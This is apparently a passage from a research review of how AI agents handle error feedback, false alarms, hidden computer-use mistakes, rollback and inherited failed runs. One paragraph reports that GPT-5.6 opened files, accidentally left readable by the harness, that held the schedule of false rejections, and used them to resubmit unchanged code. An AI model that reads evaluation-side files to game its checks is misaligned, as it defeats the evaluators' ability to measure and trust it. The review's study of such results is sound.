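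One reason may be that agents keep working from the same wrong diagnosis. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents kept repairing the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, which accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. Each repair was plausible on its own, and the repairs continued for a median of 21 steps.

Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of bare rejection did in the continuing conversations, and more than four rounds did in the fresh ones. The agent could not read the tests, but a name alone can reveal a lot. In the decorator example, one failing test was called `test_argument_decorator`, which would have pointed GPT-5.6 to the behaviour it had removed.

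### How much detail helps

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put this in terms of information theory. Let L be the faulty line in a program, τ the full record of values as the program runs on a failing test, y the value it returns, and b the verdict, pass or fail. The run determines the returned value, and the returned value determines the verdict, so

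I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ).

A pass/fail verdict gives at most one bit of information about where the fault is, and usually much less. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is right. Finding it takes about 10 bits, but testing one edit gives only 0.011 bits on average, because the result is nearly always "still wrong". An agent that succeeds after a bare rejection must get most of its guidance from elsewhere, such as rereading the specification or running the code.

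A model may not be able to use all the information it receives. Adnan and Kuhn took tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in five repair attempts with ordinary error messages. They then gave the models the failing program with each variable's value written next to the line that produced it. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the models solved 299 of the 1,014 remaining tasks this way, compared with 227 using the same number of fresh attempts. When the values were recorded for every failing test instead of just the first, the count fell to 261. On contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the annotated programs did no better than fresh attempts, with 22 of 449 tasks solved compared with 29. Adnan and Kuhn argue that recorded values can expose a slip, like a wrong condition, but are little use when the model has misread the task or chosen the wrong algorithm, because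 they then accurately describe a program that does the wrong thing.

The kind of detail in the feedback also matters. On one repair task in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), a model changed its code substantially after generic feedback, but its hidden-test pass rate stayed at 14.3%. Feedback about the particular errors raised the rate to 46.9%. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text adventure games in which a program checked their proposals. Success rose by 42 to 44 points when a rejection included the location of the failure, the value found there and the permitted alternatives. Without the alternatives, success stayed close to the level with raw error messages. However, a list of permitted alternatives is part of the answer, and a failing test seldom provides one.

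For short programs, the amount of detail in the feedback may hardly matter. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of an earlier study, found that test results were the most effective feedback overall, but that what it calls simple feedback was competitive and did slightly better on HumanEval. A ten-line function has few places where a fault could be, whereas a BOBA-Bench agent may have to search a whole project and eight earlier requests.

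### Gains and costs over a whole chain

Under the benchmark's normal rules, with a fresh conversation for each request and one repair round after each failure, the bare message raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models it was too large to attribute to chance. In the continuing conversations, completion was stricter because every request had to pass before the next one began. There, the message raised completion by 8 to 16 points for all five models tested.

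The average gain is small compared with the share of tests repaired because a chain needs all of its failures repaired, and a failure at request 20 gets no repair round. The verdict came from the hidden tests, so it was better than most agents could expect in practice. Jarmak calls such experiments "correction under privileged supervision" and notes that they measure a deployed agent's performance only if the agent has an equivalent source of feedback.

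The repair rounds added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model. They also caused the 3-to-9-point rise in regressions mentioned earlier. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this rise to the fresh conversation, in which the agent has to relearn how the code works before it can fix it. Rounds that named the failing tests broke passing tests more often. With Claude Opus 5.5, 12.0% of those rounds did so, compared with 7.2% after a bare rejection. But they also repaired far more, so the agent made 3.7 successful repairs for each damaging round instead of 2.3.

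Without an outside message, switching four of the models to other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, never increased the number of completed chains. When each chain was run eight times, between 60% and 84% of chains were completed in at least one attempt, 12 to 30 percentage points more than in the first attempt. But a user would need the same outside check to know which attempt had succeeded.

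### False alarms

People watching an agent sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this with two models on 100 chains, in continuing conversations. They sent the agent the usual message after every real failure and after a random share of its correct submissions. The table gives the percentage of chains completed.

| Model | No messages at all | No false alarms | 10% of correct work rejected | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
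|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 64 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 44 | 60 | 58 | 54 | 46 | 49 | 47 |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered performance by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit, though both models still did slightly better than with no messages. With only 100 chains per cell, the smaller differences mean little.

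A single false alarm did little harm because the agents usually responded with a change that left the work correct. They broke it in only 1.4% (GPT-5.6) and 1.7% (GPT-6 Astra) of cases. These small risks add up over 20 requests. When half of its correct submissions were rejected, GPT-5.6 faced about seven false alarms per chain, for a combined risk of roughly 10% (7 × 1.4%). This matches the 10 chains in 100 that ended because of a false alarm. The needless repair rounds also used about a third of all its model calls.

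False alarms do more damage in fresh conversations, where the agent has no memory of why it wrote the code that way. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms led the agent to break a passing test, counting only the runs that had finished. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of chains with accurate messages, 69% with no messages, and 67% when half of its correct work was rejected.

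These false alarms were also vague. A specific but mistaken complaint could be worse, because it gives the agent a particular wrong change to make, as the outdated test reports did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

After a false alarm, the agents almost never resubmitted their correct code unchanged. GPT-5.6 did so only 1.4% of the time. The figure was 11.3% in an earlier run, in which the harness had accidentally left files containing the schedule of false alarms in a folder the agent could read. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts, and those attempts account for the difference.

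## How computer-use agents notice mistakes, or fail to, from what they observe

A coding agent can usually check its work by running something like a test suite, but an agent that files an expense claim or orders lunch through a desktop rarely has that option. It has to judge its work from what each action returns, which may be a screenshot, a web page's structure (a text listing of its fields, buttons and labels), the output of a terminal command, or a tool's response, such as a success message.

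### What the agent cannot see

None of these shows the whole machine. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, lists what may be out of view, including application memory, hidden parts of a page, network state, files and databases. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a desktop as

s = (v, h, p, r, c),

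where *v* is what is visible, *h* is hidden application state such as the clipboard or which field has the keyboard focus, *p* is saved files, *r* is the running processes, and *c* is the context of the task. A screenshot is a function of that state, o = R(s), and different states can produce nearly the same picture. A saved document may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar.

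If two states produce the same screenshot, an agent cannot tell them apart by reasoning about it. The agent has to take an action whose result depends on the difference, such as reopening a file. This often takes little effort, but the agent must first suspect that something may be wrong.

Models also struggle with changes that are visible. Pillai and colleagues gave models three screenshots from one recorded desktop session in shuffled order. The best model ordered them correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The screenshots could be minutes apart, so the task is harder than spotting the effect of one click.

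The software between the agent and the screen also introduces errors. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to evidence that did not match the live screen. In one, a browser agent declared a file-saving task done without writing the file. In another, the screenshot showed the button but not which window would receive the click, and the click went to the wrong window.

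Even an accurate response can hide a mistake. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a study of agents that work through tools, gives the example of an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool returns a success message because the operation worked, and the message would be the same whichever line the customer meant.

### Errors that show at once and errors that stay hidden

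If a click should open a dialog and none appears, the next screenshot reveals the mistake. Agents often recover from such errors quickly. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs, both successful and failed. On desktop tasks, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors without help, with a median of two steps from error to recovery. Where the annotators could identify when an agent recognized its error, it usually did so about one step after making it. On web tasks, agents fixed 32.8%.

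Fixing only some errors did little to help agents complete their tasks. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none.

Other mistakes leave a screen that looks normal. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for the wage figure from a user's most recent tax return. The page lists returns for 2024 and 2023, and the agent opens the one for 2023. That page is a real return, so nothing on it looks wrong. The agent could discover the mistake only by comparing the year with the request or going back to the list.

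In another case, an agent miscounts ten award categories as nine and orders nine trophies. A third agent creates five events in the computer's own calendar instead of the shared online one. All five appear on the screen as intended, but nobody receives an invitation.

An agent can also overlook evidence that is visible on the screen. In one run, the agent tried to type a command, but it never reached the terminal. The screen showed an idle, empty prompt, but the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps. More observations of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent kept misinterpreting them.

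### Taking over after a hidden mistake

Hu and colleagues built CUA-Recovery to measure how agents deal with mistakes like these. They used a simulation of an office worker's computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and tax returns. They joined short tasks into longer workflows, so that agents had to take some values from earlier work instead of being given them in the instructions. A mistake in that work could then spread to later steps. A reference run recorded the correct value at every step.

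Six agents attempted the workflows. For each failed run, the researchers located the *root cause*, the earliest action the agent never undid and before which the task was still solvable. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each history contained exactly one mistake. They then replayed the run up to the root cause, or 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps beyond it, and let an agent take over. From 619 failed runs on 100 tasks, they obtained 2,250 erroneous states, which human annotators checked.

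Planning and perception errors, such as using the wrong records or misreading a page, caused 57.3% of the failures. Wrong clicks and typing errors caused 19.1%. In the remaining 23.5%, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

The errors became evident in 602 of the 619 runs, with a median delay of 17 steps. In 361 of those runs (60%), the evidence appeared only at the final step, too late for the agent to act on it.

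In the main experiment, each agent resumed its own failed runs. It received the task and the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning of an error, and could take up to 100 more steps. A model judged whether the agent, in its first three passages of reasoning, recognised a problem with the earlier work. A recovery counted as full if at least one of three attempts met every requirement of the task. The table gives the range over the six takeover points.

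| Agent | Erroneous states | Source tasks solved from a clean start | Error noticed | Full recovery in any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
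| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

The highest awareness in any cell was 44.0%, and the highest recovery rate was 25.5%. Both figures are based on few cases because the strongest agents seldom failed. GPT 5.5 supplied only 69 states, or about a dozen per takeover point.

The awareness rates measure early suspicion. Every takeover came no later than the step where the error became evident in the original run, and an agent that noticed the problem ten steps after taking over would count as unaware. A low rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent never noticed the error.

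Agents that did well from a clean start were not reliably better at noticing their errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the source tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. These detection rates are not directly comparable, because each agent faced only its own failures, and a stronger agent's failures may be harder to spot. The clean-start tasks were also shorter than the workflows, so the gap between the clean-start and recovery columns overstates the harm from the errors.

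Whether agents notice mistakes also depends on how much they look for them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agents spent under 7% of their budget on detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

CUA-Recovery's low rates are compatible with the 54.8% that *When to Intervene?* reports, because that figure includes errors that agents corrected within a step or two, often in runs that succeeded. CUA-Recovery excludes those errors because it covers only root causes, which are mistakes that the agent never undid in a run that failed.

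### Why noticing was not enough

Hu and colleagues also divided the resumed runs by whether the agent had noticed the error. Across the six agents, the success rate averaged 15.6% when the agent had noticed and 12.2% when it had not, the figures given earlier as an example of weak repair. Every agent did better when it had noticed the error, but by only 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

The aware agents often identified a problem and then left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. In the trophy example, an agent that realises there are ten categories after the order for nine has gone out also has to amend the order or place another one, then correct any message or spreadsheet that repeats the wrong number.

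Unaware agents almost always continued without revisiting the earlier work. Some probably succeeded because their error needed no diagnosis, such as when the original run had stopped too early and carrying on could complete the task. Others may have noticed the mistake later.

The small gap doesn't isolate the effect of noticing. Agents may be more likely to notice errors that are easy to fix, which would exaggerate the benefit, or errors that have already done a lot of damage, which would hide it. The success rates also come from a program that checked the final result of each run, whereas the recovery rates in the table come from a model that graded each requirement. The program seems to have been more lenient, because one agent's single attempts passed more than 31% of the time, while no agent exceeded 25.5% in the table even with three attempts.

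Dokme and colleagues ran a more controlled test by varying what they told the agent. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in customer-service, function-calling and personal-app tasks, and recreated the state right after each error. They then had twelve models continue from there under four conditions, but ran only ten of them on the personal-app tasks.

| What the model learned about the error | Error corrected | Recovery complete |
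|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% |
| That an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% |
| What the action had changed, with guidance on repairing it | 11% | 5% |

A complete recovery also required the agent to finish the task and, in customer-service tasks, to tell the customer about the error. The researchers knew of a working fix for only 57 of the 129 errors, so even a perfect agent might have scored well below 100%. But the same pattern held for errors with a known fix. In the function-calling tasks, guidance raised the number of runs in which the agent corrected these errors from 10 to 70 out of 228, while a notice or the location made almost no difference.

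Most of the models were open-weight. In the customer-service tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of the errors unaided, 29% after a notice, 37% when told where the error was and 42% with guidance. The other eleven corrected none until they received guidance. Even when told about the error, none of the eleven mentioned it to the customer in more than 6% of runs, so they may not have registered the notice at all.

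Capable agents can use a notice that something is wrong even if it gives no details, as they did in BOBA-Bench. Coding agents have an advantage with such notices because they can rerun the program to find the problem. An agent that has changed the wrong phone line, however, has to work out the right one from the conversation.

### Why later takeovers can raise awareness and lower recovery

The agents in CUA-Recovery could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so an agent that took control 25 steps after a mistake could no longer see the screenshot of it. When agents took control at 25 steps instead of 20, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its recovery rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, while its recovery rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

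Hu and colleagues suggest that an error becomes easier to notice as its effects spread, but harder to diagnose once the evidence of how it began is gone. In the tax example, a later form might show a wage that conflicts with the one the agent copied. The agent would then know that a figure was wrong, but not that it had opened the 2023 return. To find that out, it would have to return to the tax application and recheck each step. By then it might also have copied the figure into other documents, which would all need correcting.

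The evidence for this explanation is weak, though the explanation is plausible. Awareness fell over the same interval for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, although their recovery rates fell too. The later takeover points also contain different failures, because they include only runs that lasted long enough with the error still hidden. A direct test would give agents the same states with and without the missing screenshot.

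### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to recover. On a separate set of 377 workflows, they had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from erroneous states with hints. The first hint identified which step was wrong. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the observation that conflicted with that step. If eight more failed, a third also identified the affected data. If all 24 attempts failed, a teacher model tried once.

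The researchers kept the first continuation that passed the final check, then removed the hint. This produced 8,577 examples in which an agent whose history contains an error notices it and completes the task, apparently unprompted. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on these examples. As a control, they trained another copy on a matching amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

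| Training data | Error noticed | Requirements met after takeover | Full recovery | MyPCBench tasks solved | Odysseys tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The first three result columns average over the takeover points, using Qwen's own failures. The last two show performance from a clean start, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The researchers built the workflows from short MyPCBench tasks. Odysseys consists of live web tasks outside the training environment, so its rise of 10.8 points can't come from familiarity with the same applications. Successful runs alone produced a rise of 4.3 points.

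The control supports the idea that models learn something from examples of recovery that they do not learn from successful runs. It does not show how much the teacher contributed, since the teacher made 3,350 attempts and some of its solutions presumably entered the training set. Training also improved awareness far more than full recovery, which stayed below 2%. Once 20 or more steps had passed since the mistake, neither the original model nor the one trained on recoveries completed any task.

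The trained model did better on some failures from other agents. When it took over immediately after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it recovered in 16.6% of cases, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. When it took over 15 or more steps after the mistake, it did slightly or clearly worse than Kimi-K3.

### Recovery on shorter tasks

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design on shorter desktop tasks. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases drawn from the failed runs of 12 agents. Human experts located the original mistake and repaired unrelated earlier ones. The tested agent takes over at a depth of 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps, and the run can last up to 50 steps, including the inherited ones. A model judges from the agent's first thought after the takeover whether it is aware of the mistake.

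| Agent | Error noticed | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |

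Every agent's success rate fell between depth 0 and depth 5, by between a third and two thirds for those in the table. Depth 0 may not be an error-free baseline for measuring how much the error lowers success. Bu and colleagues describe the history at depth 0 as still correct, but their account of how they built the cases implies that it already includes the wrong step.

The two GPT 5.1 rows suggest that noticing an error is also not enough when an agent cannot click accurately. In the second row, GPT 5.1 planned the actions and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find things on a screen, located where to click. This pair noticed about the same share of errors as GPT 5.1 alone but succeeded more than twice as often at depth 5. GPT 5.1 alone probably chose the right action in many cases but could not click accurately enough to carry it out. Its low success at depth 0 fits this explanation.

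Agents noticed and repaired more mistakes in GUI-RobustEval than in CUA-Recovery. No model appears in both studies, but the OpenCUA family allows a rough comparison. Five steps after the mistake, OpenCUA-32B succeeded 25.9% of the time in GUI-RobustEval, while the larger OpenCUA-72B never recovered fully in CUA-Recovery. GUI-RobustEval's tasks are shorter, which leaves less to repair, and its errors are simpler. About 44% of its error labels concern wrong clicks, typing or settings, compared with 19% of the root causes in CUA-Recovery.

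Success rates by error type support the contrast between visible and hidden errors. Averaged over the agents, the success rate was 45.4% after a typing error and 43.1% after the agent used the wrong button or menu item, but 16.7% after it misunderstood the goal and 12.7% after it worked on the wrong file, column or slide. Mistyped text is visible on the screen, while the wrong column looks much like the right one. Some of these error types have only a few dozen labelled runs or fewer.

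Bu and colleagues also trained agents to recover, with a method called RoTS. For each of 20,000 tasks, they collected several attempts and arranged them in a tree, where attempts that began the same way shared a trunk. On successful branches, the system returned to points where a critic model predicted the agent would choose badly, and let it continue to produce new mistakes. On failed branches, another model compared the failure with neighbouring attempts, located the probable mistake and wrote advice for an agent that resumed from that point. After removing steps that the critics marked as wrong, the researchers trained agents on 800,000 steps, a tenth of which showed an agent correcting a mistake.

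Those corrections helped much more when they fixed agents' mistakes than when they fixed people's own. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 steps, a model trained only on human demonstrations noticed 15.6% of errors and succeeded in 10.4% of cases. Replacing a tenth of the data with people's corrections of their own mistakes raised these rates to 17.2% and 11.5%. Using corrections of agents' mistakes instead raised them to 26.6% and 19.5%. Kumar and colleagues' self-correction training likewise relied on a model's own mistakes.

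Raising the share of corrections in the data from 10% to 30% reduced success on ordinary OSWorld tasks from 21.4% to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues attribute this drop to ineffective reflection, and found that even their final models sometimes used steps to reconsider needlessly.

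## Getting back to a working state after an error

An error message gives the agent information but does not change the state of the computer. If a command has overwritten a file, the file is still overwritten after the agent reads the message. This is one reason recognising an error so rarely led to recovery in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task in which GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a Python library that reads astronomical images, then produce a catalogue of test files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones.

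In one run, the agent carried on from there and made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents differed from the originals, so the run met only nine of the ten requirements. In another run, the agent restarted from the beginning after each failure. This restored the original files but discarded the library repair, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. In a third run, the agent returned to the moment just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repair, chose the right setting and met all ten requirements.

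### Four ways to recover

*Rollback* means returning the environment to an earlier state from which the task can still be completed. An agent can roll back by undoing actions, by resetting the environment and replaying earlier actions, or by loading a snapshot. Instead of rolling back, it can repair the damage with new actions.

| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing forward from the broken state | Knowledge of everything the error changed, and enough information to rebuild it | The original is gone, or some of the damage goes unnoticed |
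| Undoing single actions | A reverse for every action since the error | Many actions have none, and a browser's back button doesn't withdraw a submitted form |
| Resetting, then replaying the actions that came before the error | A way to reset, a full record, and an environment that responds the same way each time | Live websites, pop-ups and timing change the result, and long runs take long to replay |
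| Restoring a saved snapshot | A copy from before the error that includes everything the error touched | Anything outside the copy stays as it is |

Code is relatively easy to restore because a version-control system such as Git stores the project's files at every commit. An agent can see which lines it changed and bring back an earlier version with one command. But this restores only the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that running programs keep their own state in memory, which no longer matches the files after such a rollback. Without a memory snapshot, the agent has to replay every action from the start to recover that state. DeltaBox saves files and memory together, within milliseconds.

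An agent can also destroy the version history itself. In one task from Zhuang et al., the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover coworkers' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in commits that no branch points to, and removing the passwords means discarding such commits, so an agent that removes the passwords first loses the work permanently.

Replaying recorded actions does not always reproduce the original result. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed the actions of successful desktop runs three times each in isolated test environments, and only 64.4% of the cases succeeded all three times. Dokme and colleagues note that commands that use the network can also make replays diverge. When they restore a state for their experiments, they check database values and file fingerprints before letting the model act.

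A sent message is hard to undo because restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine does not remove the message from the recipient's inbox. A deleted customer record is just as hard to restore unless someone else kept a copy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It found that few systems could do any of these, and that the ability to undo outside effects was the rarest. Often the agent can only compensate, for example by sending a correction or asking for a refund.

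Restoring a snapshot can even make an agent repeat an action that affects the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The harness restores a snapshot from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and pays again. The bank would recognise the duplicate if it carried the same reference number, as it would from an ordinary program, but the language model makes up a new number, so the bank treats the transfer as a new payment.

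In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs that restored a snapshot paid twice, and none of the ten that didn't restore one did. Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. If the agent repeated a payment with the same recipient and amount, the harness would return the recorded reply instead of paying again.

### Does rollback help?

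Zhuang and colleagues compared rollback with forward repair from identical failed states. They collected 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row, then told the agent to try a different approach. Agents completed 8% of the tasks when they could only continue from the failed state, and 30% when they could also return to a snapshot.

They also ran GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks from a clean start. Their system normally restores the files and the agent's context together, and adds a note the agent wrote about the abandoned attempt. The table shows the results when they left out one of these parts.

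| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context but not the files was worse than never rewinding. It erased most of the agent's record of changes that were still on the disk. Leaving out the note was also worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

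These results depend on a good outside signal. After each submission, a program described the first requirement that the work failed. The runs also had no limit on steps or tokens, so the gains may partly reflect extra work. Rollback had a smaller advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents solved 78.7% of tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting and 83.1% with rollback.

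An agent that rolls back also has to choose how far back to go. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) aims for the latest saved state in which the cause of the failure is absent. Going back further discards good work, and not going back far enough leaves the cause in place. The system keeps general facts from the abandoned attempt but drops claims about the current state. For example, the location of a thermometer may still be useful after a rollback, but the agent is no longer holding the thermometer, so the system drops the claim that it is.

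On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9% of tasks with no recovery system. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4%, notes alone to 70.5%, and both together to 76.8%. An older method reduced success to 53.5%. It rolled back about three times per task, while Yu and colleagues' system did so less than once. Frequent rollback may therefore do harm, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

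### When a state counts as restored

Many desktop and web applications offer no snapshots, so an agent has to find its own way back by clicking and typing. Bang and colleagues built a test called ReTrace to measure how well agents do this. Their criterion is that the same later actions must have the same results. If *s* is the original state, *ŝ* the recovered one, *a* the action that originally came next and T the environment's response, then recovery requires

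T(ŝ, a) = T(s, a).

ReTrace checks whether an agent has recovered from an error by replaying all the remaining actions of a successful run from the recovered state and seeing whether the task still succeeds. Matching screenshots alone can't establish recovery, because a hidden configuration file may have changed without any visible sign. ReTrace also requires a nearly identical screenshot, since a replay can succeed even if the wrong window is in front.

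This test is still incomplete, because a replay exposes only damage that affects the remaining actions or the final grade. A state would pass even if the agent had deleted an unrelated file while recovering. Bang and colleagues also compared ReTrace with human judgements. People agreed with ReTrace in 63% of the cases where it disagreed with screenshot matching, but in only 54% of those where it disagreed with GPT-5.4 as a judge. With 50 cases per comparison, the second result is indistinguishable from chance.

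Bang and colleagues measured how much going back would help agents before testing whether they can do it. They took 83 tasks that the open model EvoCUA-32B had failed on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Another model identified the step where each run first went wrong. EvoCUA-32B then made five new attempts at each task from the beginning and five from each of several later points, which the researchers recreated by replaying the run.

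Resuming from just before the error worked better than restarting, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. A restarted agent has to get all the early steps right again. Resuming from a random point before the error also beat restarting, so the agent may not need to locate the error exactly. However, the comparison leaves out cases where replaying the earlier steps failed, and these failures would reduce the advantage in practice.

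To test recovery, the researchers interrupted successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. They had the agent make a few deliberately wrong moves, then let it continue without mentioning the error. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. When they repeated the test on OSWorld with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it returned to the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had two steps and 6.4% when it had ten.

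The fall probably happens because agents carry on with the task and move further from the earlier state. An agent that fixes its mistake without returning to that state also counts as a failure here, so the low rates show only that agents rarely go back unprompted.

When the researchers instead told agents to go back and showed them a screenshot of the target, the success rate rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. These instructions handled detection and diagnosis for the agents, so the gain doesn't show that agents could have started the recovery themselves. General models gained more than EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were trained specifically for computer use. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back, but two models are little evidence for this.

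They then added recovery to whole OSWorld tasks. A separate model watched for errors and chose the state to return to, and the agent had ten steps to reach it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the reported spread between runs.

| Model | Information about the earlier state | Runs | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to that state | 3 | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 44.26 ± 1.90 |
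| Qwen3.5-9B | History up to the error | 3 | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 40.49 ± 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No history | 3 | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 40.20 ± 1.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 3 | 39.38 ± 1.17 | 41.06 ± 3.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Summary | 2 | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 2 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Summary | 2 | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Summary | 2 | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 |

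Only the gain of 4.9 points in the first row is clearly larger than the spread, and it came from the best of four variants. Bang and colleagues conclude that poor recovery can make an agent worse, but the two losses are too small and the runs too few to show this. Their examples show how it could happen. In one, the agent should have returned to an open font menu, but a terminal window covered the screen. The agent assumed the menu was still open and scrolled to look for Times New Roman.

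### Taking over a failed run

An agent sometimes has to take over after another agent has failed, and Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test of this. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, first attempted command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Whenever it failed, stronger models took over the machine as it had left it, with edited files and broken functions. In some versions, they were also given its past actions.

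The models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks in the ordinary benchmark and 11.2% when they took over tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had solved only 20.2% from a clean start, came first. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability. The drop somewhat overstates the harm from taking over, because tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed are likely to be harder than average.

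*SWE-Residual* (2026) reduces this problem by counting only tasks that the same agent had solved from a clean start. Three agents still failed 61.9% to 81.3% of the time when they inherited earlier work. Some of these failures would happen anyway, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it on a second clean attempt. The two agents that did best from a clean start failed most often when they inherited earlier work.

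In Letta's test, models did best when they received only the machine as the previous agent had left it, worse when they also received a summary of that agent's actions, and worst when they received the full list. Letta calls this *context pollution*, meaning that the failed attempt's wrong reasoning and actions mislead the new agent. Later evidence is mixed. In *ContinuityBench*, which interrupts agents partway through tasks, agents did better with a summary alone than with a summary and the full history in only 11 of 18 comparisons.

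Zhuang and colleagues' results may help explain why notes about a failure are sometimes useful. Their agent wrote a short note on what to avoid, and the harness removed the rest of the failed attempt from the context and the disk. Letta's models, by contrast, received an account of the actions while the damage was still there. Even a clean restart with good notes may not be enough if the agent follows the same plan again. *LongPuzzleBench*, a visual puzzle test, reports that the plan stays the same after recovery resets the board.

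### Checking before an irreversible action

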